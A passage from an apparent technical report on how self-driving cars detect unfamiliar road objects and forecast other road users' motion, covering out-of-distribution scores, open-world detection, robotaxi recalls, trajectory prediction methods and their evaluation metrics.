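E = −log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^s_K),

where K is the number of classes. For scores of 4, 1 and 0 the energy is −4.1, and for −1, −4 and −5 it is 0.9. Higher energy means that the object resembles none of the classes strongly. This works only if the network's raw scores really do stay low for unfamiliar things, and ordinary training gives it no reason to keep them low.

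Researchers commonly compare such scores by their false-positive rate at 95% recall. They set the threshold so that the method catches 95% of its targets, then measure the share of everything else that it catches by mistake. Papers differ in what they treat as the target. In most work on road hazards, the targets are unknown objects, so the figure is a rate of false alarms. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the threshold to accept 95% of known objects as known, and reports the share of unknown objects that are also accepted as known.

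Researchers tested several methods on nuScenes, a large set of recorded drives. Nine object categories that the detector had never learned counted as unknown. The table gives the share of unknown objects that each method accepted as known, for two versions of one lidar detector. One version groups the lidar points into small cubes, and the other groups them into upright columns.

| Method | Cubes | Columns |
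|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| Energy score | 73.8% | 89.2% |
| Training on resized known objects | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| ALOOD | 37.3% | 38.8% |

A method that ignored the object would accept 95% of the unknown ones, so the energy score in the second column is barely better than that. Li and colleagues suggest that fixed scores do poorly on lidar data because some classes supply thousands of times more training points than others, and a single formula that suits the common classes fails on the rare ones. The resizing method trains a small extra classifier on known objects, enlarged or shrunk to stand in for unknown ones. It did well with the first detector and badly with the second.

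For every labelled object in the training data, ALOOD generates a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian", often with the object's position and size, and a language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers. A small added network learns to turn the lidar detector's description of the object into similar numbers. On the road, the system compares each detected object with the stored sentences for the known classes and counts it as unknown if it fits none of them well. Its results vary less between the two detectors, but more than a third of the unknown objects are still classed as known. All four methods score only boxes that the detector has already proposed, so an object without a box gets no score.

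Li and colleagues trained their network on artificial anomalies. Their software picks a random patch of road in a lidar scan, generates a field of smooth random bumps over it, lifts the points where the bumps are highest, and labels the largest connected lump as an anomaly. No two lumps have the same shape, so the network can't memorise a type of object. The network also learns a correction for the imbalance between common and rare classes.

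The STU test set contains drives with real debris and with buckets, chairs and surfboards that the researchers placed on the road. When set to catch 95% of the anomalous lidar points, the new method also flagged 3.3% of the ordinary ones. An ensemble of networks flagged 58%, and a method that uses only the highest raw score flagged 81%. The benchmark's organizers keep the labels for these drives private and confirmed the results, so this is stronger evidence than most.

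In a side experiment relevant to the idea of an "other" class, Li and colleagues trained the network only on real objects in the recordings that belonged to no listed class. Its average precision (roughly the share of flagged points that are truly anomalous, averaged over all thresholds) was 2%. It was 67% when they used only artificial lumps of raised asphalt, and 74% when they used both and reduced the real objects' influence on training. The real objects were of only a few kinds, mostly bins, parking meters and lamps.

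The results are much worse when counted by object instead of by point. After grouping the flagged points, the method recovered only 26% of the anomalous objects on the test drives, the same share as the highest-raw-score method, which did very badly on points. The new method did make far fewer false reports. The published figures imply that about 40% of the objects it reported were real anomalies, compared with about 1% for the old one. That is a large gain for a planner that has to act on the reports, but the method still misses about three in four anomalous objects. Part of the gap between 95% of points and 26% of objects is probably due to size. A chair close to the car supplies many points and a distant bucket only a handful, so missing the bucket barely changes the share of points found. Small objects are also hard to detect with cameras. *LARAD* (2026), which assesses objects in camera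 images by how well they fit the layout of the road, is weak on very small, isolated obstacles.

### Open-world object detection

A score is only available for objects that the detector has put a box around, so other research changes the detector itself. In 2021, researchers defined a task called open-world object detection, in which a detector must find objects outside the classes it was trained on, label them "unknown", and learn their classes once someone has annotated them.

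Detectors are hard to train on unknown objects because nobody labels them. Most methods have the detector label them itself. From the image regions that match no annotated object, it picks those that look most like objects and trains on them as "unknown". Heo, Park and Park (2026), in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*, point out that it often picks part of a known object, such as half a car, or a patch of background, and then trains on these wrong labels. Their method gives known and unknown objects separate areas in the network's internal representation, computes an energy for each, and pushes background to the border between them.

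The usual measure is unknown recall, the share of unknown test objects for which the detector reports a box labelled "unknown" that overlaps the true box by at least half. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports unknown recall of 29.8% to 43.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 13.2% to 31.9% for the strongest earlier method in each task.

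The researchers found that their starting detector had already located 61% of the unknown objects and labelled them unknown. It then lost them at the last step, where the software keeps only the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, because patches of background scored higher as "not known" than real objects did. So the researchers trained a small extra part to estimate how tightly a box fits an object of any kind, and used that estimate to choose which boxes to keep. A box can fit a sofa tightly even if the network has never learned what a sofa is, so the ability to judge fit carries over from known classes to unknown ones.

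A detector can raise its unknown recall by calling more things unknown. This accounts for part of the gain in *NEST*, though with equal numbers of "unknown" reports it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as the others. In *DualMem*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the "unknown" reports of three earlier detectors. In every test, fewer than 10% matched a real unknown object. Between 46% and 71% were background, and most of the rest were known objects with the wrong label or boxes that fitted badly.

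Those percentages make the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. The test photographs have labels for only 80 kinds of object, so a detector that correctly reports any other kind is counted as wrong. Zhang, Lu and Betz relabelled the unknown objects in a related set of photographs more thoroughly and marked 1,853, compared with the original annotators' 433. Much of the background in a benchmark may therefore be real objects that nobody had labelled.

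Xiao and colleagues also found that the detectors' internal data separate unknown objects from background better than their final scores do. One detector's final "is it an object?" score ranked a real unknown object above a patch of background 64% of the time. A simple classifier using the network's internal description of the same boxes did so 91% of the time. They built a filter that compares each "unknown" box with stored examples of real objects and of background, and discards those that look like background. It removed 45–66% of the false reports from background and lowered unknown recall by at most 3.4 percentage points. But the filter needs labelled examples of the objects that are supposed to be unknown, and a developer who had those for everything that might lie in a road would not need the filter.

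These open-world results all come from everyday photographs, including scenes of kitchens and zebras. A driving system with lidar and a fixed camera position might do better or worse. The lidar figures above are the better guide because they come from real roads.

### Asking for objects in words

Open-vocabulary detection takes the list of classes as an input instead of fixing it during training. A vision-language model, trained on huge numbers of captioned images, converts both pictures and text into the same kind of numerical description. The user types "mattress", and the detector looks for image regions whose description is close to that of the word, even if nobody has drawn boxes around mattresses in the training images.

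Zhang, Gao and colleagues distinguish open-vocabulary detectors, which suit targets that people can name in advance, from open-world detectors, which never receive the names. An open-vocabulary detector makes it much easier to add a forgotten class to a car's system, but someone still has to think of the class, whether it is mattresses or kangaroos. Volvo's engineers could have typed "kangaroo" without collecting thousands of pictures, but they would first have had to notice that kangaroos were missing.

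One way to handle unfamiliar objects is to look for hazards in general rather than for specific classes. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes a system that compares each frame from a front camera with prompts such as "hazard on the road" and outputs one number for how well they match. The roughly 200 test videos show events such as a deer crossing or a pedestrian falling into the road. Annotators marked when the source of danger becomes visible and when it becomes a hazard. A dog walking beside its owner, for example, calls for braking only when it runs into the road. Because the system gives a single number for the whole image, the planner can't use it to locate the hazard and steer away. Such a system can therefore serve as a warning but can't replace a detector.

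Speed is another limit. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider large vision-language models too slow and too expensive to consult continuously from the cloud. In their design, the car drives with fast onboard software and queries the large model only when the answer would change the plan. The software constructs several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path through each, and estimates how much the path would improve if the true version were known. If the doubtful object is on the far pavement, all versions lead to the same path and the car sends no request. In simulation, this halved unnecessary requests compared with querying at fixed intervals, and the car reached its goal somewhat more often. The principle seems right, and it applies to any slow source of information. It would not help much in the street scene with 1.2 seconds to spare, where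 a request to the cloud would use up time the car needs for braking.

### One correct alarm in 500

Suppose that a developer has a detector for unknown objects that is far better than those on nuScenes. It catches 95% of unknown objects and raises a false alarm for only 5% of known ones. Suppose also that one object in 10,000 is unknown. Among 10,000 objects, the detector then raises

0.95 correct alarms and 0.05 × 9,999 ≈ 500 false ones,

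so about one alarm in 500 is right (one in 527, to be exact). If the car passes 10,000 objects in an hour of city driving, it gets an alarm every seven seconds.

Most of the alarms are false because unknown objects are rare, and a moderately better detector wouldn't change that. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be right. These results depend heavily on the assumption that one object in 10,000 is unknown, which is an invented figure. If one in 100 were unknown, about one alarm in six would be right. Kösel and colleagues caught about 63% of unknown objects at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would make one alarm in 800 right if one object in 10,000 were unknown.

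Under the threshold rule from the previous section, acting on an alarm that is right one time in 527 means accepting 526 false alarms for each real object. Nobody would accept that many emergency stops, but easing off the accelerator 526 times could be reasonable if the object might be a sofa in the lane. The car can also ignore most alarms, because they will be about things nowhere near its path.

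A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors had the same error rates and erred independently, a car that reacted only when both raised an alarm would be reacting to an actual unknown object about once in 29 times, and would miss nearly 10% of unknown objects instead of 5%. The second detector adds nothing when both make the same mistake, for example on an odd-looking advertising trailer.

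### Finding obstacles without naming them

A car can avoid an object without classifying it. With lidar, the software can estimate the road surface and treat anything that sticks out of it as an obstacle. This requires only geometry, so it needs no training examples.

A lidar is mounted 2 m above the road, and a box 30 cm high lies 40 m ahead. The lowest beam that clears the box reaches the road at 40 × 2 ÷ (2 − 0.3) = 47 m. The box therefore reflects beams at 40 m that would otherwise have hit the road farther on, and the 7 m of road behind it produces no echoes. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 14 cm apart in height at 40 m, so about two of them hit the box. At 80 m only one does, and the software has to distinguish a box from a bump in the road using a single row of points.

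Thin things fare worse. A level chain 2 cm thick across a driveway lies between two beams most of the time. At 40 m a beam hits it with a chance of roughly one in seven, and at 15 m roughly two in five. (Real beams widen with distance and real chains sag, which improves the odds somewhat.)

Occupancy prediction extends the idea to cameras and to places that the sensors cover poorly. A neural network estimates a three-dimensional occupancy grid made of small cubes. If each cube is 40 cm wide, an area of 80 by 80 m up to a height of 6.4 m takes 200 × 200 × 16 = 640,000 cubes. To train the network, developers can combine the lidar scans from a whole drive, mark the cubes where echoes came from, and train the network to predict those cubes from the camera images of one moment. Nobody has to label the objects by class, and a sofa fills cubes just as a car does.

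With this approach, a system can detect that something is there without assigning it a class, but detection still depends on the training data. In ordinary recordings, the cubes just above the lane ahead are nearly always empty or full of vehicles, and a network can learn this pattern. Lidar points from an unfamiliar object may not prevent an error, since the network that mislabelled the armchair as "road" had lidar points from it.

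Even a perfect map of occupied cubes lacks information the planner needs about whether an object is solid, whether the car can drive over it, and how deep any water is. Steam from a manhole and a dense bush both return laser pulses, and a flattened carton and a paving slab can fill the same cube to the same height. Water can instead be a hazard that the geometry doesn't show, because it either looks flat or returns hardly any echo, and neither signal reveals its depth.

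The planner also has to estimate whether an unknown object will move. *NEST* contrasts an unfamiliar zebra, which may walk off, with a fallen tree. Its second component tries to assign each unknown object to a broader category, such as animal or furniture, by learning what the category's known members have in common while allowing for members it hasn't seen. The label "animal" would be enough for a planner to leave a wide gap. Without any category, the software has to use a default assumption, and Uber's software assumed that unknown objects stand still.

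### Four American recalls

US vehicle manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Four filings by robotaxi companies concern things in or on the road that were neither vehicles nor people. The companies own the cars, so these "recalls" were changes to software, maps or operating rules. The table separates detection (registering that something is there), recognition (working out what it is or what it would do to the car) and response.

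| Recall | Detection | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Worked | Failed | Followed the wrong assessment |
| Waymo, chains and gates, 2025 | Possibly failed | Not stated | Possibly failed |
| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | Worked | Worked at least in part | Failed |
| Zoox, heavy smoke, 2026 | Failed | Not reached in time | Came too late |

Every developer knows about poles, chains, floods and smoke, so the recalls are poor evidence about unforeseen objects. They are better evidence of how much can go wrong with objects that developers anticipated. Four filings, three of them from one company, can't show how common each kind of failure is.

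On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide: the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface; the perception system gave it a "low damage score"; it stood in the car's intended path; and nothing else that the car would have avoided was near it. The filing does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, the software detected the pole but rated it harmless, and geometry alone could not establish whether the pole was solid.

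The last of the four conditions may explain why testing didn't catch the error. Wherever a bin or a parked car stood next to a pole, the car would have avoided both, so the wrong score would have had no effect. The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) asks how such a score could have passed peer review, simulation and road tests, and guesses that the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. Waymo changed the software and added the missing road edges to its maps.

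The causes of the collisions with chains and gates are harder to judge. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to the way the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", and does not specify which applied to which crash. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt. The arithmetic for thin chains makes a detection failure plausible for some of the collisions, but less so for those with gates, which have far more surface for a lidar to detect. A gate that is mostly gaps might still appear passable, though. Waymo had identified the problem before NHTSA opened its investigation, but the improved software reached the whole fleet only at the end of 2024, two years after the first of these collisions. Waymo says the update made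 such collisions much less likely, but the filing gives no figures to verify this.

With the flooded road, detection clearly worked. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". On faster roads the software could slow for such water without stopping. Slowing down is a sensible response to a doubtful alarm, as the base-rate example suggests, because it causes little disruption when the alarm is false. But it is the wrong response to possible deep water, since a slower car still drives in. The word "potentially" suggests that the software had not determined the depth, in which case recognition was incomplete as well, but what it had detected was enough to justify stopping.

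The event took place in San Antonio during extreme weather, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). On the same day, Waymo stopped operating when and where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. Waymo in effect narrowed its operational design domain, which is possible for heavy rain but would not have worked for the pole.

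Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had the clearest failure of detection. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty car that encountered heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid a fire scene where emergency crews were working. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it out. The filing describes the defect as software that may not "detect and respond to" heavy smoke, while NHTSA (2026), in its letter acknowledging the recall, mentions only the failure to detect. The hard braking shows that the software registered something only after the car had entered the scene.

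Smoke is hard for every method in this section to handle. It has no fixed shape for a detector to put a box around, and a system that treated all smoke as solid would stop for exhaust fumes. Here the smoke was dangerous mainly because of what it hid. After the car had backed out, the firefighters put traffic cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records and had new software on all 105 affected cars by 15 July. It describes the update as an enhancement of an existing ability to detect smoke, so its engineers had already planned for smoke, but for less of it than the car encountered.

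## Predicting what other road users will do next

Even with perfect perception, the car in the street scene would have to predict what other road users will do. Suppose its lane is clear, but a pedestrian stands at the kerb 40 m ahead and a van waits in a side street beside her. At 50 km/h the car will reach them in 2.9 seconds, and whether it can keep its speed depends on where they will be by then.

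### Sources of uncertainty about motion

The most common source of uncertainty is hidden intention. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that pauses at a stop sign and may then go straight on or turn. Its position and speed are the same in both cases until the driver moves off. Most of this uncertainty is aleatory, as it is for the pedestrian at the kerb.

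Other road users also react to the automated vehicle. The van driver may pull out if the car slows and wait if it doesn't, so the right forecast depends on the car's own plan. Recordings are a poor guide because each one shows only how a driver responded to what the other car actually did. Simulation doesn't easily fill this gap. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* that common test simulations either replay recorded road users, who can't react, or use simplified models of behaviour. They warn that this can build in an "others always yield" bias. A planner tuned in a simulation with this bias can score well by pulling out in front of people.

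People also break rules. A predictor trained on ordinary traffic assigns most of its probability to lawful paths, which is usually correct. It can learn common violations, such as rolling through a stop sign, from the recordings. Driving through a red light at full speed is much rarer, so any estimate of its probability is based on a handful of cases and has high epistemic uncertainty. In an extreme case, the design of Uber's software in Tempe did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

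Some objects move in ways the predictor doesn't model. An articulated bus bends in the middle, and a pickup on a tow truck can travel backwards. Each of these situations has led to a robotaxi recall. This uncertainty is ontological, meaning that the true motion is missing from the candidates the predictor considers, so assigning better probabilities to those candidates doesn't help.

### How the error grows with time

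If the van accelerates at a rate a that the car doesn't know about, a forecast that assumes constant speed is wrong after t seconds by

½ × a × t².

If a car accelerates at 3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary driving, a prediction that assumes constant speed is off by 1.5 m after one second and 13.5 m after three. A moving car can also brake at that rate, so after three seconds its possible positions cover 27 m of road, about six car lengths.

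Measurement error adds to the forecast error more slowly than unknown acceleration does. The camera pair in the earlier example measured speed to within about 0.64 m/s after a second of observation, which adds about 0.64 m to the error in the predicted position one second ahead and 1.9 m three seconds ahead. At three seconds, the unknown acceleration adds about seven times as much error, so better sensors improve the forecast only slightly.

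For longer forecasts, the formula overstates the error because a braking car eventually stops. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² from 50 km/h stops after 4.6 seconds, having travelled 32 m. At constant speed it would cover 111 m in eight seconds, so by then the error is 79 m instead of the 96 m the formula gives, and it is still growing. A planner that kept clear of every position the car could reach would hardly ever move in traffic, although some planners do use such reachable sets under added assumptions. Prediction methods instead estimate which of these positions are likely.

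### From tracks and a map to several trajectories

*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a learned predictor. The predictor takes as input the recent track of every nearby road user (position, velocity, heading, size and type at each step) and a map made of line segments with attributes for the traffic rules. An encoder network turns this input into a numerical description of the scene. A decoder derives several shorter descriptions from it, one for each candidate future. A small final network turns each shorter description into a trajectory and a confidence score.

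Developers train the predictor on recorded drives. They cut a recording at some moment, give the network the part before the cut, and compare its output with the part after it. Nobody has to label the drivers' intentions, because the recording shows what the drivers did next. But it shows only one of the possible outcomes. If a van turned right, the recording does not show the left turn that its driver might equally well have made.

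Many predictors interpret their output as a mixture of normal distributions. For K candidate trajectories, the probability density of a future path y is

p(y) = p₁ × g₁(y) + p₂ × g₂(y) + … + p_K × g_K(y).

Here pₖ is the probability of candidate k. The density gₖ(y) is a product of normal distributions, one per time step. Each is centred on the candidate's position at that step, and its covariance describes how far the road user may stray from that position. The product treats deviations at different steps as independent, which is unrealistic because a van that is ahead of its predicted position after two seconds will usually still be ahead after three.

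A predictor that outputs only one trajectory does badly at junctions. Suppose that half of the drivers go straight on and are 20 m ahead after three seconds, while the other half turn right and are 10 m ahead and 10 m to the right. Training that minimises squared error moves the forecast to the average, 15 m ahead and 5 m to the right, which is probably on the pavement at the corner, where no driver goes. This forecast is 7.1 m from each outcome, so its squared error is always 50 m². A forecast of "straight on" has a squared error of zero half the time and 200 m² otherwise, or 100 m² on average. A predictor that outputs two trajectories, each with a probability of 50%, can represent both outcomes.

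### Winner-takes-all training

The obvious way to train a mixture is to maximise the density it gives to the recorded paths. In practice, the candidates then tend to drift together until they are nearly identical. Most developers therefore use winner-takes-all training. The network proposes its K trajectories, and the training procedure finds the one closest to the recorded path. If that is candidate w, the penalty is

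−log p_w − log g_w(y).

Training moves this one trajectory towards the recorded path and raises its probability. The other trajectories become less probable but don't move. A trajectory for a left turn can therefore stay in place even after the model has trained on thousands of recordings of right turns.

Wu and colleagues show that this procedure amounts to K-means clustering, a standard way to divide data into groups and represent each group by its average. The trajectories cover the possible futures well, but their probabilities depend on how finely the method divides each manoeuvre. Predictors often start with 64 candidates, many more than there are distinct manoeuvres.

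Suppose that 60% of drivers go straight on at various speeds, 30% turn right and 10% turn left. The network predicts twelve trajectories for going straight, two for the right turn and one for the left. Each straight trajectory then gets a probability of 5%, each right turn 15% and the left turn 10%. If a planner only has time to consider the three most probable trajectories, it keeps both right turns and the left turn and drops all the straight ones, even though most drivers go straight.

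Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters by reducing 64 candidates to five in different ways. The table shows results for one predictor, Wayformer, as the distance between where the best of the five ended and the true final position.

| How the five trajectories were obtained | nuScenes | Waymo Open Motion Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The five most probable | 8.3 m | 11.0 m |
| Merging neighbours by weighted average | 3.1 m | 5.0 m |
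| Training the network to output only five | 3.0 m | 3.7 m |

The 64 candidates therefore included good forecasts that the probabilities did not identify. Merging is only a partial remedy, because it averages again. Averaging similar right turns does no harm, but averaging turns with straight paths produces another path that nobody takes. This may be why merging raised the share of complete misses on the Waymo data from 70% to 76%, even though it halved the average error.

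A second remedy keeps the candidate trajectories unchanged and retrains only their probabilities, crediting each candidate in proportion to how well it fits the recorded path. With the five most probable candidates, this reduced Wayformer's error by 31% on nuScenes but by only 6% on the larger Waymo dataset. If the planner always needs the same number of trajectories, training the network to output exactly that many seems better, and Wu and colleagues recommend it.

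Zhou and colleagues change the training rule. Their network produces trajectories in sequence, each taking account of the earlier ones, and the rule credits the first that comes close enough to the recorded path, even if a later one comes closer. This encourages the network to use the later trajectories for other possible paths. Compared with winner-takes-all training of the same network, complete misses fell from 15.0% to 14.6% and the ranking of the trajectories improved, but the average final error rose by about 4 cm.

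They also argue that the confidence scores need not add up to one, because only their order matters for planning. This is doubtful, because the car should respond differently to a 40% chance that the van pulls out than to a 2% chance, even if that outcome ranks second in both cases.

### Scoring a forecast

Four measures dominate the literature. The first three come from comparing every predicted trajectory with the true one:

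- minADE, the minimum average displacement error, is the distance between predicted and true position, averaged over all time steps, for whichever trajectory has the smallest average.
- minFDE, the minimum final displacement error, is the distance at the last time step for the trajectory that ends closest.
- The miss rate is the share of cases in which every trajectory ends farther from the truth than a threshold. The threshold is often 2 m, and in Waymo's benchmark it varies with the scenario.
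- The negative log-likelihood is −log p(y) for the true path y, so it is large when the predictor gave a low density to what happened.

Minimum-error metrics such as minFDE and minADE score only the best predicted trajectory, which is chosen after the outcome is known, but the car has to act before then. Suppose that a cyclist swerves into the lane and that one of six predicted trajectories ends 0.3 m from her true position. One predictor gave that trajectory a probability of 60%, and another gave the same trajectory 2%. Both have a minFDE of 0.3 m, and their minADE and miss rates are also the same. A planner that ignores trajectories below 5% would leave the cyclist no room if it used the second predictor. The negative log-likelihood differs because the probability contributes −log 0.60 = 0.5 for the first predictor and −log 0.02 = 3.9 for the second.

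A compromise called brier-minFDE adds (1 − p)² to the minFDE, where p is the probability the predictor assigned to the closest trajectory. The two predictors score 0.46 and 1.26 on this metric.

Displacement error also doesn't account for direction. If a model predicts that the pedestrian will stay at the kerb but she steps 1 m into the lane, a benchmark with a 2 m error threshold still counts the forecast as a success.

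### Results on two large benchmarks

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 500,000 segments of recorded city driving, and Argoverse 2 is a similar collection with detailed maps. Zhou and colleagues compiled the following results from the 2024 and 2025 competitions and from published papers. Each result uses six trajectories per forecast. Newer entries may have scored better.

| Benchmark | Predictor | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
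|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, single road users | ModeSeq | 0.53 m | 1.08 m | 12.4% |
| Waymo, single road users | MTR v3 (several models, raw lidar data) | 0.56 m | 1.11 m | 11.0% |
| Waymo, interacting road users | Parallel ModeSeq | 0.77 m | 1.69 m | 37.8% |
| Waymo, interacting road users | IMPACT | 0.97 m | 2.27 m | 43.2% |
| Argoverse 2 | ModeSeq | 0.63 m | 1.26 m | 14% |
| Argoverse 2 | QCNet | 0.65 m | 1.29 m | 16% |

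The authors developed both ModeSeq versions, and the parallel one won Waymo's interaction challenge in 2025. Wu and colleagues report much larger errors on the same Waymo dataset with a different set-up, so figures are comparable only within one study.

The average final error was about a metre, but in roughly one case in eight none of the six predicted trajectories ended close enough to the truth. For interacting road users, each forecast had to be right about everyone involved at once, and all six failed in more than a third of cases. If forecasts for two road users each missed 12.4% of the time, independently of each other, at least one would be wrong in 23% of cases. The actual failure rate was higher than this, probably because six joint forecasts must cover many more combinations and because people who are negotiating for the same piece of road are harder to predict.

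The Argoverse figures also indicate how good the predicted probabilities are. ModeSeq's brier-minFDE is 1.87 and its minFDE is 1.26, so the probability term contributes 0.61. A predictor that always gave the closest trajectory 22% would also get 0.61, and one that gave all six trajectories an equal 17% would get 0.69. By this measure, the probabilities from the best single predictor in the comparison are only modestly better than equal weights. The calculation is somewhat unfair to ModeSeq, since two of its trajectories may describe the same turn and split the probability between them. Even so, the six trajectories are clearly more useful than their probabilities.

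### Confidence regions of the wrong size

A planner uses the covariance around each predicted position as well as the weights, and the covariance can also be miscalibrated. If a two-dimensional normal distribution is correct, the true position falls within one standard deviation 39% of the time, within two 86%, and within three 99%. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, checked these shares for several networks that predict 4.8 seconds of a pedestrian's path from the previous 3.2. For one widely used network on a street scene called ETH, 67% of the true positions fell within two standard deviations instead of 86%, and 82% fell within three instead of 99%.

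Training on the negative log-likelihood should produce regions of the right size, since it penalises regions that are too small or too large. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue that networks do not achieve this balance in practice. Overfitting is a likely contributor, because a network that has nearly memorised its training paths makes small errors on them and so learns to predict small uncertainties. The researchers' alternative training method directly penalises any difference between the expected and observed shares. On the same scene, it raised the 67% to 78% and the 82% to 90%, but the predictions were still overconfident.

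A simulated robot then crossed recorded crowds using each predictor. With the recalibrated version, it reached its goal more often in 10 of 16 comparisons and less often in 5. In the most striking case, the new training nearly tripled the average position error, from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, but halved the calibration error, and the success rate rose from 80% to 91%. The robot also took twice as long, so part of the gain came from caution. The increase was only five more successes in 44 trials, and results for a small robot among pedestrians may not carry over to a car at 50 km/h. Still, the result shows that a planner can do better with a less accurate forecast if the stated uncertainty is well calibrated.

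### Passing class uncertainty to the predictor

Perception errors affect the forecast through the tracks, class labels and map it relies on. In the Tempe crash, the software passed on only one label at a time, so each new label changed the assumed motion. A predictor that received "60% bicycle, 40% pedestrian" could instead allow for both kinds of motion.

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* with two predictors that share the same basic network. HAICU receives the class probabilities at every step, and Trajectron++ does not. A third forecast assumed that every road user keeps its current velocity. They trained both networks on PUP, a set of recordings that includes class probabilities, and also tested them on nuPlan, a benchmark without class probabilities. The table gives the minFDE for the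 best of five samples.

| Forecast | PUP, 3 s | PUP, 8 s | nuPlan, 3 s | nuPlan, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 1.54 m | 12.25 m | 0.81 m | 10.22 m |
| HAICU | 1.36 m | 11.75 m | 0.91 m | 12.44 m |
| Constant velocity | 2.79 m | 12.24 m | 1.35 m | 9.07 m |

At three seconds, the class probabilities reduced the error on PUP by 12%, and HAICU's error was half that of the constant-velocity forecast. At eight seconds, HAICU's advantage over constant velocity was only 4%, less than the statistical uncertainty of the figures. On nuPlan, the constant-velocity forecast was the most accurate of the three at eight seconds. Its five samples differed by only centimetres, so they were effectively a single forecast, compared with five from each network.

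Constant velocity does far worse than HAICU on negative log-likelihood, scoring 3,155 against 1.7 on PUP at eight seconds. The researchers gave the constant-velocity model a fixed standard deviation of 14 cm, however far ahead it predicted. With that spread, an error of 1 m along one axis adds 25 points to the score and an error of 10 m adds 2,500. A version whose stated uncertainty grew with time would have been a fairer baseline. HAICU's calibration error was higher than that of Trajectron++ at three seconds (0.20 against 0.16) and slightly lower at eight.

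The study also tested a planner in nuPlan's simulator using each method's forecasts. With eight-second forecasts, the overall driving score was 0.79 for HAICU, 0.72 for constant velocity and 0.55 for Trajectron++. Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's higher score to the propagation of uncertainty, but nuPlan contains no class probabilities for HAICU to use, so something else helped it there, perhaps its narrower predicted distributions. Its lead over constant velocity is also little more than one standard error. The three-second result on PUP is better evidence that class probabilities help.

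### Passing map uncertainty to the predictor

A predictor that expects cars to follow lanes depends on the lane positions in its map. Some systems draw this map from camera images while driving, and the lane lines become less reliable with distance. *Uncertainty Matters*, by Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), treats each line as a row of points with a joint covariance. If a calibration error shifts one point to the left, its neighbours have probably shifted too, and the covariance can represent this. The researchers trained the map network first, froze it, and then trained a predictor that received the lines together with their uncertainty. These are the results on nuScenes for their best map network.

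| Map given to the predictor | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate (2 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines without uncertainty | 0.38 m | 0.78 m | 8.5% |
| Uncertainty for each point separately | 0.37 m | 0.74 m | 7.6% |
| Uncertainty shared along the line | 0.34 m | 0.66 m | 5.6% |
| Map drawn in advance by people | 0.34 m | 0.65 m | 5.4% |

The shared covariance closed nearly all of the gap in forecast accuracy between the network's map and the hand-made map. The stated uncertainty may explain only part of this improvement, because training with it also made the mapped lines more accurate. The network with the shared covariance scored 0.59 for map quality on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for the version without uncertainty. The cause of the improvement hardly matters to a developer who only wants better forecasts, but it would matter if a planner used the covariance to decide how much to rely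 on a lane.

### Rare situations

Average errors mostly reflect ordinary driving, so researchers have begun to collect rare scenes separately. Sun and colleagues took 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset and had annotators compare the paths proposed by automated planners with an expert driver's path, marking any that added a danger. The annotators marked 65% of the paths from a planner called Poutine and 51% of those from one called RAP, although Poutine's paths were closer to the expert's on average (2.44 m against 2.62 m over five seconds).

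The study concerns the car's own planned path, not its forecasts of other road users, but the objection applies to both because both are scored with the same displacement measures. These measures treat a one-metre error towards a pedestrian the same as a harmless one-metre error along an empty lane. The study's percentages are less certain than this objection, because three of the five annotators belonged to the project and the instructions asked annotators to count every plausible danger. The researchers also removed scenes where the future was obviously uncertain, which are the ones where prediction is hardest.

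The way rare scenes are selected for a dataset affects what a predictor can learn from them. *nuReasoning*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from the test fleet of the American developer Motional. A vision-language model rated the difficulty of each candidate clip from 1 to 10, and human experts checked those rated 5 or higher and confirmed 82%. A clip qualified only if the unusual event made the recording vehicle change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes.

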